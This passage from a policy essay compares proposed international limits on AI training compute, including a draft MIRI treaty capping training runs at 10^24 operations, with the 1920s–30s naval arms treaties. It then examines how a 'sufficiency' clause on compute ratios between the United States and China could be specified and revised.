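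China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, comes closest to a general principle. It holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, regardless of their size, strength or social system. An equal right to develop AI does not require equal compute. Britain was similarly willing in 1934 to recognise Japan's equal sovereign rights without giving it an equal fleet. But the initiative also rejects efforts to block other countries' AI development, and by that standard even a generous ceiling would be unacceptable if Washington imposed it on China alone.

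David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Beijing may want to protect the market for Huawei's chips and avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. That explanation is more likely than China already having enough chips, because Chinese developers complain of shortages. If it is right, Beijing cares about who controls its compute as well as how much it has, and a larger quota of American chips would not give it that control.

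### One ceiling for everyone

Some proposed treaties would give every country the same limit. The best developed is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett et al., 2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. The coalition would also monitor every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s.

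At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations, so a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could not exceed the limit quickly. The limit is about a sixth of the estimated compute for Kimi K2.5 and a sixty-sixth of that for GPT-5. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it now, but warn that new methods could weaken it.

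An equal ceiling on training compute suits the goal of preventing an uncontrolled superintelligence. If such a system would endanger everyone, the United States and China both need nobody to build one. The amount of compute that would be dangerous is the same whichever country uses it. In the naval treaties, by contrast, each side feared the other's fleet and wanted to limit it.

The same ceiling would not make the two countries equally secure against each other. They already have different models, and a country that trained a powerful one before the agreement could keep using it unless the agreement prohibited this, while a country without one could no longer train its own. The draft also does not limit the two countries to equal total stocks of chips. If the United States kept ten times as many chips as China, it could run ten times as many copies of a model with the same computing needs,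 even though the same ceiling would apply to new training runs in both countries.

Better algorithms would also let one side do more with the same compute. If its methods were 2.8 times as efficient, about one year's progress at the recent rate, it would get as much from 10^24 operations as the other side would from 2.8 × 10^24. The draft would ban research that advances towards superintelligence to keep such gaps from growing, but researchers would still have the knowledge they had already gained. If efficiency kept improving 2.8-fold a year despite the ban, 10^24 operations would be enough to match GPT-5 about four years after its release.

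Countries' defences also vary. If two countries find new flaws equally fast but one takes two months to deliver a patch and the other takes six, equal compute would leave the second exposed to each flaw for three times as long. Norman Davis made much the same objection in 1936 to Japan's proposal for a common upper limit on fleets.

A ceiling meant to prevent superintelligence does not have to solve this problem, but governments may refuse to sign if they think the ceiling leaves them vulnerable to a rival. The weaker side might ask for help patching its software, or for limits on the use of existing models in cyberattacks, instead of a higher training limit.

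### What a sufficiency clause would have to state

The Washington treaty named no task for either side, but a clause that gave a country "enough" compute would have to name one. "Maintaining leadership" would not qualify, because no amount of compute completes it. A usable task might be keeping below 5 percent the share of flaws in a country's payment systems that only an attacker has found. The clause would also need to name the stronger side's essential task, so that both governments could check whether any ratio is sufficient for both tasks.

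The clause would need a unit and a rule for assigning chips to countries. The Diffusion rule counted what a company owned, the H200 condition counts shipments of one product, and the November rule counts what a data centre provides to certain customers. By these methods, one chip in Malaysia could count towards both an American company's total and a Chinese customer's limit. A clause about training could use operations per run as its unit, but one about cyber defence would also have to count the compute used to run models.

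The clause would also have to state how far the attacker's disadvantage lowers the required ratio. At sea, a 30 percent loss of strength on the voyage lowered the ratio Japan needed for an equal battle from 100 to 70 percent. In software the effect can be much smaller. Suppose, in the earlier model of two sides searching a fixed set of flaws, that the attacker's search comes across each flaw five times on average. The defender then needs 60 percent of the attacker's effort to meet the 5 percent standard. If lacking the source code makes the attacker's effort half as effective, the defender still needs 58 percent, because even the weakened search finds most of the flaws. In this case, a clause that borrowed the naval discount would set the ratio far too low.

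The figures would need an early revision date. Article XXI of the Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, compute would multiply about 2,000 times in eight years. In the search model, if both sides' efforts grew that fast for one year, the ratio needed for the same task would fall from 60 percent to about 23 percent. If programmers kept adding flaws, the ratio might not fall at all, and the revision clause would also need a standard for patching speed.

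Frequent revision is also risky, because a government that expects a worse ratio from the next review has a reason to act before then, as Japan's navy did when it expected its ratio to fall after 1941. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on the formula for each revision. Each review would then update the measurements without reopening what each side is entitled to defend.
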